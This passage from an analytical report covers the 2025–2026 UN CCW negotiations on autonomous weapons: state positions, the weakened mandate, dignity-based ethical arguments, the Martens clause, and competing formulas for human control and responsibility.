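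Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Switzerland all let the report through, even though it fell below what they had called a minimum a day earlier. Any of them could have blocked it, but a veto is more useful to a state that can accept having no text. If Austria had blocked the report, the Review Conference would have had no agreed elements to build a treaty on, while the United States and Russia would have been left with existing law, which both consider sufficient. American approaches to other capitals suggest that the United States had some reason to want a report, and Russia said publicly that it had an interest in one. But both had less to lose without it, and Brazil's 2025 statement had already shown how much the other side wanted to move on.

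In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Austria found it "quite below our expectations", but still no small achievement. Human Rights Watch listed the deletions but still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The American and Russian reasons

The United States publicly gave one reason, that the report had to state the law correctly and identify anything that was not law. It added that states are party to different treaties and hold different legal views, so a statement about the law can be true for one state but not for another.

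This explains some of the deletions better than others. Predictability and reliability are engineering terms with no settled legal meaning, so a lawyer could reasonably object to them in a passage about legal duties. Narrowing "international law" also fits, if one thinks that only the law of war governs attacks in war. The deletion of ethics is harder to explain, because the phrase came under "should", which already marked it as something other than law. The best legal argument against the phrase is probably that its position, read literally, made ethics a means of obeying the law, which a careful lawyer might refuse to say. The December text described human judgement and control as "needed to ensure" compliance with international law, and listed regard for ethics as one of the ways to achieve that control. But moving the phrase to a separate sentence would have solved that problem without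 deleting it.

A second possible reason is that the United States is rewriting its own rules on autonomous weapons and may not want to promise the old ones to 127 other states. President Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive in June 2026, and the new version had not appeared by late September. The existing directive dates from 2023, and several of its provisions resemble what the delegations deleted in Geneva, as 凤凰网 notes, citing the Post. The timing fits the diplomat's remark about a harder American line over the previous six months, but no American official has given this reason.

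Russia was more direct, telling the other parties a week after the adoption that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript. It considered existing international law fully applicable and argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce the negative effects of war. It repeated the view from its 2024 reply that each state should choose the form of human control. It also welcomed the report and hoped that the Review Conference would endorse it, presumably because the report required nothing new of Russia.

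The two governments arrived at the same deletions for different reasons. The East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank quoted by 凤凰网, attributed the American position to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI, and the Russian position to distrust of Western-led multilateral norms. It added that both countries are nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council, so they have similar interests in arms control generally.

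### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report to the Review Conference recommended that the parties endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Austria warned beforehand that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the issues the group had left open. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

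Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November, Løvold reported from Geneva. Once the conference got under way, the main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for it, according to the legal news service Jurist. About a dozen states wanted to finish negotiations within a year. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. By the stricter measure of calling for negotiations, the count in September had been 76.

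Løvold recorded how the wording changed from there:

| When | Wording under discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
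| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

"Consider and formulate" comes from the 2023 mandate, so anyone who preferred it to "negotiate" was in effect proposing to repeat the three years that had just ended. "Prohibitions and restrictions" closely matches the full title of the CCW, the treaty under which the states were meeting, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". Every party had accepted these words when it joined, but Russia reportedly objected to them, presumably because in a mandate they would have committed the group to a particular kind of result.

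The argument over the instrument's purpose had a similar outcome. By Thursday evening the draft described its main task as to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Friday's "framework protocol" would have developed further rules "where appropriate". A concept such as dignity, which has no fixed meaning in the law of war, would have had to enter under one of those exceptions.

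Løvold heard from delegates in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Whether or not this was true, it was effective because it left the others to choose between his text and none, and on the Friday night the majority kept making concessions to him. The American position was milder, and according to Jurist it favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions.

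The parties went slightly further than their 2023 mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and agreed to elaborate the instrument itself. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

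Under the new mandate, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. Once it has a draft, the group will recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Because the group works by consensus, any party can block the text and, later, the decision on its legal status.

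## Human dignity and the appeal to ethics

The word "dignity" appears in neither the December 2025 draft nor the September 2026 report. Yet dignity is the basis of the best-known moral objection to autonomous weapons, that a machine should not kill a person even where a human soldier could lawfully have done so. The word is common in agreements on AI in general, and some of the governments that avoid it in Geneva have accepted it in those agreements.

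### Three meanings of dignity

In its broadest sense, dignity means inherent worth. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) opens by recognizing the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family. On this view, people have dignity because they are human and cannot lose it, so a torturer violates a prisoner's dignity without reducing it. Almost every government accepts this view, probably because it explains why people have rights without settling what any particular right requires.

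Dignity can also be a legal right that a person can invoke in court. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives every individual a right to respect for their dignity. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, obliges all state authority to respect and protect human dignity.

The narrowest meaning of human dignity is a ban on treating people as mere objects. It goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means, but not merely as a means, because the driver freely agreed to the trip. The political scientists Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), find this ban in the first article of Germany's Basic Law. The article only declares dignity inviolable, and German scholars and judges developed the ban from it.

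In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state would be using the passengers as mere objects in an operation to save other people. But it saw no such violation if only the hijackers were on board, because the state would then be holding them to the consequences of their own choices. The ruling implies that a human decision to kill can violate dignity, and that killing an attacker can be compatible with it. Anyone who objects to machine killing on grounds of dignity therefore has to show how using a machine violates dignity in a way that killing by a human does not.

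### The argument against machine killing

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the classic attempt in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. With a step that its defenders often leave unstated, the argument is:

1. Killing a person is acceptable only if someone makes a moral decision about that person.
2. A machine cannot make a moral decision.
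3. When an autonomous weapon selects its own target, no human has made the decision about that person either.
4. The weapon therefore kills someone about whom nobody has decided, and this wrongs the victim even if the strike is lawful.

Heyns defended the need for a decision by arguing that a human being has to "internalize" the loss of each life. This argument fits a police shooting better than a war. An army may lawfully attack enemy soldiers simply because they are soldiers, and an artillery crew that shells a trench knows nothing about the people in it. If every killing required a moral decision about the individual, most killing in modern wars would not meet that requirement. Heyns also made a more cautious argument, that delegation to machines prevents a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". The artillery example does not refute the cautious argument, but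 that argument supports only a ban on removing deliberation that armies could have kept.

He argued that machines cannot decide because they lack "morality and mortality". He thought it might be inherently wrong to let weapons choose whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law of war and saved lives on average. This argument matters more now than in 2013 because current AI models can produce a reasoned case for sparing someone. Anyone defending his premise has to say that producing such a case is different from understanding what it means to take a life, which is plausible but hard to prove.

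The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) provides the best support for the unstated step, that no human has decided either. A person who activates an autonomous weapon gives it a technical description of a target, an area and a period of time, but does not know which target it will attack, or exactly where or when. A human who controls a weapon directly can look at a lawful target and decide not to fire. But the difference is one of degree. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon against one bunker for five minutes knows about as much as the artillery crew does, and the ICRC acknowledged disagreement about at what point a decision has passed to the machine.

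The philosopher Peter Asaro made a stronger claim in 2012. According to Heyns, Asaro argued that international humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to decide on lethal force, so any death resulting from an automated decision is an arbitrary deprivation of life. If Asaro is right, all strikes decided by automation are unlawful and the ethical argument is not needed. Few governments have accepted that reading of the law, and the dignity argument is more useful to those who reject it. In the ICRC's version of that argument, how a person dies matters as well as whether they die, and this includes the process that led to the decision. The ICRC also quoted Heyns telling the CCW in 2016 that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons", which applies the ban on treating people as objects to targeting.

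Heyns openly called the moral question an "overriding consideration". If machines may not make these decisions, then no level of technical competence can justify using them. A state would have to refuse an autonomous weapon even if it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would. The main ethical case for these weapons is that their greater precision will reduce civilian deaths, a claim the ICRC considered contentious because nobody had supplied the evidence. If the evidence came, defenders of dignity would have to accept some avoidable civilian deaths so that enemy soldiers are not killed by a machine's decision, and many people who like the argument would probably hesitate to accept that.

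### A sniper, a landmine and an autonomous weapon

Suppose a soldier is walking along a road in wartime, armed and unhurt, and an enemy weapon kills him. No treaty binding the enemy forbids the weapon, and no civilian is nearby.

| Question | Sniper | Landmine | Autonomous weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose this soldier? | The sniper | Nobody | Nobody, unless the operator's description fits only him |
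| What sets off the attack? | A decision | His weight on the ground | A match between sensor data and a target description |
| Can anyone spare him at the last moment? | Yes | No | Only if an operator is watching and has time to stop it |
| What if he tries to surrender? | The sniper can see it and must hold fire | The mine explodes anyway | It depends on whether the designers provided for this, and whether it works |

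The landmine is the worst case under the dignity argument. Anyone who thinks that an autonomous weapon wrongs the soldier it kills has to think the same of a mine, which the Pentagon's law-of-war manual called a rudimentary autonomous weapon. Heyns accepted this and wrote that the lack of human decision was among the reasons for the ban on landmines. The history only partly supports him. In Rosert and Sauer's account, campaigners won the ban by presenting mines as weapons that cannot tell a soldier from an innocent civilian. Dignity would also require the ban, but most states agreed to it for another reason. The 1997 treaty also leaves anti-vehicle mines legal, although they too kill without anyone deciding about the people in the vehicle.

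The sniper may also fail to respect his target, since he may fire out of hatred or, like the mine, without any thought. A human decision gives the target a chance of mercy but does not guarantee it. Heyns himself noted that soldiers bring "a capacity for depravity" as well as grace and compassion.

The comparison therefore supports the principle that, when there is time, someone should be able to spare the person targeted. This is narrower than the principle most campaigners state. It would rule out most autonomous weapons designed to hunt people, but allow a ship's automatic defences against incoming missiles, where nobody has time to think and the target is an object. It gives little guidance on artillery, which is a weakness because armies will often use autonomous weapons in much the same way as artillery.

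### The critics, and the case for putting dignity first

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objected in 2016 that people use the word "dignity" too freely to condemn whatever they find repellent. He also doubted that a victim's dignity depends on whether the bomb came from a crewed aircraft or an autonomous one. The British computer scientist Amanda Sharkey was more sympathetic. She concluded in 2018 that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do so too. Because the concept is also ambiguous, she advised campaigners to argue as well that autonomous weapons may be unable to comply with the law and may make the world less stable, and not to rely on dignity alone.

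Rosert and Sauer gave the opposite advice, that campaigners should base their case on dignity. Campaigners had mostly argued that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, an argument that had worked against landmines and cluster munitions. But engineers might solve that problem, and the objection would then no longer apply. It also implies that machines may kill any number of soldiers, provided they spare civilians. An objection based on dignity covers soldiers too, and it would still apply if sensors improved.

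Defenders of the appeal to dignity replied to the charge of vagueness by pointing out that proportionality and unnecessary suffering, two central concepts in the law of war, are vague too. This reply is only partly convincing, because decades of military manuals and legal argument allow an officer to learn roughly what those concepts require. There is no comparable guidance on what dignity requires in decisions about targets.

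They give two answers to the objection that a dead soldier is dead, whoever killed him. They quote Asaro, who says that without a meaningful human decision such deaths are "meaningless and arbitrary", and they argue that a society which no longer has to concern itself with killing may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms. The second reason is stronger, but it concerns the society that does the killing, so someone could accept it and still agree with Birnbacher that the machine does the victim no additional wrong.

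Rosert and Sauer also conceded that dignity was not "a crucial point of reference" in the CCW. They thought this mattered less because the talks would quite likely move elsewhere, as earlier efforts on landmines and cluster munitions had. Seven years later the talks are still in the CCW. Rosert and Sauer's advice may have suited the General Assembly and the public, but the expert group wrote its text in the forum where the two expected dignity to have little influence.

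The ICRC seems to have drawn that conclusion itself. Dignity was one of its central ethical concerns in 2018, but the word did not appear in its August 2026 request that the expert group prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC argued that such weapons would risk attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers, that police forces might come to use them, and that armed groups could acquire them. It used moral language only in public. In the same month, its president and the UN Secretary-General renewed their joint appeal for a treaty, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) carried the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

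Other campaigners kept using the word in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called for the same ban in January and cited the loss of human dignity, along with algorithmic bias, as a reason. Neither approach got the ban into the text, which suggests that the military powers were resisting the restriction itself and that better wording would not have changed much.

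### Dignity against existing law

Austria and the Philippines are among the few states that based their 2024 replies on dignity. A somewhat larger group is willing to discuss ethics in public. When the General Assembly held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, it set aside a session for ethical considerations. Nine states (Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Ireland, Mexico, San Marino and Switzerland) and the Holy See spoke in that session, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). No nuclear-armed state did. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel had all spoken the day before, after a briefing by the chair of the expert group.

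The group had looked broader in 2018, when the ICRC listed 33 states that had raised ethical concerns or referred to the Martens clause at CCW meetings, including France, India, Pakistan and Türkiye. But governments that raise ethical concerns do not necessarily want a rule. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day of the 2026 talks that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty, and that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities.

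States that consider existing law sufficient have several reasons, some better than others. International humanitarian law already covers every weapon and prohibits those that are inherently indiscriminate. The United States argued in 2017 that autonomy could help armies comply with that law. In September 2026, India warned the parties against the "stigmatization of emerging technologies" and reminded them that states face different security realities, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. India understood the dignity argument correctly, because Rosert and Sauer openly say they aim to stigmatise these weapons. A rule based on dignity would also treat careful and reckless users alike, whereas existing law distinguishes between them.

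At the March 2026 session, some delegations opposed certain concepts, especially those related to human control, because the existing law of war did not include them (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan answered that states should ask whether a safeguard can meet the challenges of the 21st century, not whether its wording has appeared before. Dignity as a limit on targeting would fail a test of prior legal use, but if every state applied that test, the law could never deal with anything new.

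The appeal to existing law also fails to answer the dignity argument, which is about whether a lawful strike can still be wrong. A government can fairly say, however, that other states do not share the moral view and that a consensus text cannot impose it on them.

Some defenders of dignity have tried to get around this by appealing to human rights law, which is built on the concept. Panama told the expert group in 2026 that the law of war is not the only branch of law that applies in armed conflict, according to a United Nations transcript. Rosert and Sauer ranked human rights law above the law of war as a legal framework for the question. If Human Rights Watch is right that the final text refers only to the law of war, the September cuts made this approach harder too. A week later, Panama regretted the loss of "ethical considerations". Austria and Switzerland also complained of deletions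 in that part of the debate, but only Panama mentioned ethical considerations.

### What the Martens clause can and cannot do

The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS kept one older appeal to ethics. It provided that in cases not covered by treaties, civilians and combatants remain protected by international law derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers call this the Martens clause, after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Delegations there could not agree on whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters. Martens proposed the clause so that they could adopt a treaty without settling the question.

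The Martens Clause prevents a government from arguing that whatever the treaties do not prohibit must be allowed. It also gives states a reason to write new law. As the ICRC pointed out, the treaty that 122 states adopted in 2017 to prohibit nuclear weapons describes their use as abhorrent to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The clause can also guide judges, and the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA) has proposed adding a version of it to the preamble of a planned treaty on crimes against humanity, to help courts apply the treaty "consistently with humanitarian principles". ABILA's *Martens Clause* (2026) sets out the wording and the reasons.

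It is much less clear that the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology, but in the same opinion it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. The ICRC reports a debate over whether the clause is a binding test for weapons or an ethical guideline. Heyns treated it as binding, while Rosert and Sauer called it controversial and warned that relying on it invites another legal dispute.

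Autonomous weapons raise two more problems for the clause. It applies only in "cases not covered" by treaties, and the December text also stated that international humanitarian law "applies fully" to these weapons, so a government could argue that there is no gap to fill. Its opponents could reply that existing treaties regulate the effects of an attack but do not settle whether a human must choose the target. The second problem is how to find out what the public conscience dictates. Rosert and Sauer cite surveys in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI. A majority of 55 per cent is fairly weak evidence of what the public conscience dictates, and governments may answer that they speak for their publics.

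The clause's position in the draft also limits its effect. In den Bosch placed it in the part that, as Acheson reported, deals with existing legal obligations, while the rules specific to autonomous weapons came in the next part. Its wording closely follows the preamble of the CCW, which every party has already accepted, and the ICRC considers the clause customary law. Deleting it would therefore have changed no state's duties. It counts as "preamble only" on the scale used here, and even then it preserves only a general appeal to humanity, since it does not mention dignity.

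The adopted report probably contains the Martens clause, though the evidence is indirect. Going by the ICRC's references, the July draft had five paragraphs between the definition of an autonomous weapon (paragraph 25) and the first prohibition (paragraph 31). The December text had five general principles in the same place, with the clause as the fifth. The paragraph numbers that Türkiye cited on the last evening fit the same layout, and France told the parties the following week that the report included "the main preliminary principles". A late deletion is possible but unlikely, because the language was already agreed and placed no burden on any party.

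### Dignity in general AI agreements

Three widely cited agreements on AI in general all name dignity, and do so in the provisions on what governments or developers should do.

| Text | Wording | Force | Who has accepted it | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Dignity is "the intrinsic and equal worth of each individual human being"; people "should never be objectified" | Voluntary | 193 member states at its adoption | No exclusion, but limited to UNESCO's mandate |
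| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Those who develop or use AI should respect "freedom, dignity, autonomy of individuals" and other values | Voluntary | 47 adherents in May 2024, including the EU | No exclusion |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Each party shall adopt or maintain "measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" | Binding on states that ratify it | Early signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel | National defence is outside its scope |

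In UNESCO's text, dignity combines people's inherent worth with a ban on treating them as objects. The OECD only lists dignity among other values and does not define it. The Council of Europe's convention gives dignity its own article, which uses "shall" to state a duty. That duty binds a state only after it ratifies the convention, not when it signs. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

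Dignity seems to survive wherever states leave military use out, and the behaviour of individual governments supports this. The United States and Israel signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024, and that same year both sent the UN replies on autonomous weapons that did not mention dignity. Russia and China accepted the word at the G20 in 2019, when the group copied it from the OECD's principles, and again at UNESCO in 2021.

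Only the Council of Europe's text excludes defence. UNESCO's Recommendation includes the sentence "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." Taken literally, that covers weapons, and it is close to what Austria has been asking for in Geneva. Russia, China, India and the United Kingdom were members of UNESCO when it adopted the Recommendation. (The United States and Israel were not. The United States rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.) The four governments presumably accepted the sentence because the text is voluntary, "as a rule" permits exceptions, and UNESCO has no authority over armies.

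The forums also differ in what language is already agreed. UNESCO and the Council of Europe have worked on human rights since the 1940s, and dignity is agreed language in both. Delegates there include it by default, while delegates to the CCW have to justify adding it. Part of the apparent effect of the military subject may therefore be an effect of the forum.

Military treaties can also refer to dignity. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, prohibit "outrages upon personal dignity" against people who are taking no active part in the fighting, such as prisoners and the wounded. The preamble of the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions recognises the inherent dignity of their victims. Both provisions protect people who are out of the fight or have survived an attack, but neither limits whom an army may attack or how it makes that choice. Austria and the Philippines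 want to use dignity to set such limits.

So the military subject matters, but mainly because a commitment to dignity would constrain the military powers there, whereas it constrains states very little in the general texts. The Council of Europe's convention lets each party choose its own measures on dignity, though it separately requires all parties to protect human rights in their use of AI. The official commentary gives the dignity article some content by warning against reducing individuals to "mere data points". Costa Rica and Fiji made the same complaint about autonomous weapons in almost the same words. A party may breach the convention if its welfare office reduces claimants to data points, but the convention does not apply if its army does the same to the people it targets.

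## Human control and responsibility

The dignity argument is about whether a machine may decide to kill at all. Most governments prefer to discuss what the person in charge of the machine has to do, and since 2013 they have argued mainly about which words should describe that role.

### Three formulas

Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 commentary on British policy. It wanted such control over each individual attack, and later said that this requires the weapon to be predictable and reliable and the user to have accurate information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings. Somebody must also be able to intervene in time and be accountable afterwards. A commander who could not say roughly what a weapon would hit, or who had no way to call it off, would not meet this standard.

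The American formula is a few months older. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander has to think carefully about whether the weapon suits the mission, but the phrase does not require anyone to watch the weapon after launch. In a 2018 working paper, the United States told the expert group that the appropriate level varies between weapons and between functions of the same weapon, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

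The rest of the directive is more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the period and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The American military's own rules are therefore stricter than the phrase alone suggests, though President Trump's revision of the directive, still unpublished in late September, may change them.

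The revision could also affect companies. Varella quotes the alleged wording of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which bars the military from letting the company's AI independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive's central requirement concerns human judgment, so a lawyer could argue that it does not trigger this clause. Even if the clause did apply, the Pentagon could loosen OpenAI's limit by rewriting its own policy.

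The CCW's formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines the other two, taking "appropriate" and "judgement" from the American one and "control" from the campaigners' one. It leaves out "meaningful", and UNODA lists a side event at the final session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The new phrase was unclear enough that In den Bosch, the group's chair, wrote a background paper about it in 2025, which Reaching Critical Will includes in its list of documents.

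Pakistan distinguished human judgement from human control that September, the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 reported in October 2026. On Pakistan's account, human judgement means deciding under the law of war whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. A commander would also need human control, which is the power to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it midway, or changing its method or target.

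### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, developed a theory of what the campaigners' phrase means. It builds on work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. The paper adapts this idea into two conditions for human control over machines.

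The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including the people and organisation around the machine, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a truck because it carries ammunition. If it turns out to carry refugees instead, the reason for the attack is gone, and a system that tracks the commander's reasons will not fire. A weapon that recognises only the outline of a truck will attack anyway, so it fails the condition unless someone else in the system can notice the refugees and stop it.

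The second is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An untrained officer's signature on an order does not meet this requirement by itself.

Under this theory, a weapon can be under meaningful human control while nobody is watching it, and a person at the console does not guarantee control. The theory therefore allows more autonomy than most campaigners would. It is also quite demanding, because a commander's reasons include proportionality, which depends on a target's military value at that moment, and no sensor can determine that value by observing a vehicle. The theory's main weakness is that it does not settle whose reasons count when a designer and a commander disagree, or how closely a system has to track them, so it would be hard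 to turn into a treaty clause.

### A ship's gun, a search drone and a target list

Three cases show where the formulas differ.

Many warships carry guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can find and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so no officer can judge each shot. An officer instead decides when to switch the gun to automatic and can switch it off again.

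The second weapon is a drone that searches 400 square kilometres for six hours and attacks any vehicle that matches a description. Its commander studied the area carefully before launch but has no radio link to the drone afterwards.

In the third case, software produces a list of people to attack, and an officer approves each name in about 20 seconds. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli officers had worked this way with a system called Lavender. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

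| Formula | Ship's gun | Search drone | Target list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningful human control | Passes if the defence against one salvo counts as one attack | Fails, since nobody can intervene | Fails, since the officer knows too little |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Passes | Can pass on the strength of the decision to launch | Fails |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Passes | Depends on the limits on time, area and targets | Does not apply |
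| Tracking and tracing | Usually passes | Fails if the sensors miss what matters | Fails if the officer cannot check the reasons |

The gun passes every test because almost anything that flies low and fast towards a warship in battle is a threat, so its sensor data closely match the crew's reason for firing. The match is not perfect, though, and in February 1991 the gun on the American frigate Jarrett fired at decoys that the battleship Missouri had released, hitting the Missouri with some rounds. Tracking failed for a few seconds, but tracing did not, because a trained crew had put the gun in automatic mode.

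Pakistan was right to want both "control" and "judgement", because neither word is enough for both the target list and the drone. If "control" means only the power to say no, the officer with the target list has it, since they can veto every strike, yet they add almost nothing. The United States made this point in its 2018 paper, arguing that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little or no judgement. The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group, called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control for much the same reason. "Judgement" is not enough for the drone, because the commander may have judged very well at noon and be unable to do anything about the refugees who arrive at four.

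The CCW formula does not apply to the target list because of the adopted definition of an autonomous weapon. As quoted by EJIL: Talk!, it covers only systems that can attack "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Twenty seconds of attention is presumably an intervention. An army could therefore take a weapon outside the text by adding a person and a button, provided the weapon could not attack without them. (The definition depends on what a system can do, so a weapon with an optional button would still count.)

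### Why states object to "control" and to "judgement"

Continuous control needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Armies have therefore added autonomy to drones for the last stretch of an attack, when jamming is often worst, and they do not want a rule against doing so. Manual control can also make a weapon less accurate, since a homing missile usually hits the target its operator chose more reliably than a hand-guided one. On the last afternoon of the talks, Türkiye said for the record that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. Neither Article 36's elements nor Pakistan's definition would require such constant control.

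The United States went further in March 2026, rejecting the term "human control" and proposing "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this would not protect civilians, as Varella reported. Good faith is a weak standard because a commander who honestly but wrongly believed that the search drone could cope with a crowded town would meet it. "Care" has a more respectable origin in the Pentagon's directive, which requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care, but a careful commander may still have no way to stop the attack.

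By the last session, states were arguing over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement", which Hankyoreh 21 describes as one of the sharpest disputes of the week. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted to keep the first version, because under the second a machine might exercise the control by itself. Greece also preferred the first version but accepted the second, saying that the text "clarifies that such control is exercised by humans", according to a United Nations transcript. The report used the second version, which gave the American side a text without the phrase "human control" and let the other side keep both "judgement" and "control".

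States also disagreed about its meaning afterwards. Austria and Russia had both joined the consensus. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria told the parties a week after the adoption that humans "must always remain in control", while Russia maintained its view that states should decide on the forms of control.

### What limits on time, area and targets add

Limits can solve part of the drone problem without a radio link. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS included a measure to restrict the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out on its own. Another measure was to ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself.

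Time and area matter most when a commander's information can go out of date. A drone that searches 400 square kilometres for six hours covers 2,400 square-kilometre-hours. One that searches two square kilometres for 20 minutes covers less than one square-kilometre-hour. If civilians move around equally often in both places, the first drone has over 3,000 times as many chances to encounter someone the commander did not expect. This estimate is crude, but it shows why a careful decision before launch can be enough for the shorter, smaller search but not for the larger one.

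Limits on what a weapon may attack reduce the number of things it can mistake for a target. A drone that attacks only active military radars will meet fewer civilian look-alikes than one that attacks trucks. Deactivation helps only if somebody notices the problem and can communicate with the weapon. A self-destruct timer needs no communication link, but it stops the weapon only at the end of the set period. A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage if the other measures fail.

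The ICRC asked states in August 2026 to keep the level of detail in these measures, but they did so only in part. Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the June draft and found that states had removed the cap on attacks and a rule that a weapon's targets and mission settings may not change substantially without a person's action or approval. States probably deleted or rewrote that rule during the final night, because Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission settings on the last afternoon. The limits on time, area and types of targets and the provision on deactivation presumably remain, since the published accounts do not list them among the deletions and most of them repeat what the group had agreed in 2023.

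### A requirement, or a means of obeying existing law

An earlier version of the rolling text contained a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. This would have made human control a requirement in its own right, since a state using such a weapon would have violated the ban even if every strike was otherwise lawful.

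By December 2025 the draft no longer contained the ban. It described human judgement and control as "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of a weapon comply with international law, and it used "should" for the measures to achieve it. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in the same revision In den Bosch moved the provision from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. The new sentence made compliance with existing law the only purpose of human control, although the move implied that control adds something to that law. In January one delegation unsuccessfully asked for a ban on systems that do not allow such control.

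Suppose a state developed a weapon that needed almost no human involvement and followed the law of war as reliably as a good officer does. Other states could have objected under the earlier ban that nobody controlled it. Under the later wording, the state could reply that very little control was appropriate in this context because the weapon complied with the law. The Philippines and others who want human control for moral reasons would find nothing in the text to counter that argument.

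In den Bosch still called human control "a requirement" when he presented the adopted report. It is a requirement in the sense that the group agreed it is necessary for complying with existing law, which Israel had not accepted as a legal rule in 2024. Human control therefore survives as an operative but voluntary concept and a means of obeying existing law. Beyond that, its content now consists of whichever measures are still attached to it.

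### Responsibility, the strongest survivor

States have agreed on responsibility much more easily than on human control. One of the eleven guiding principles of 2019 is that humans remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. A third warns against describing autonomous weapons in human terms. This supports the other two, because people can more easily blame a machine if they think of it as an agent.

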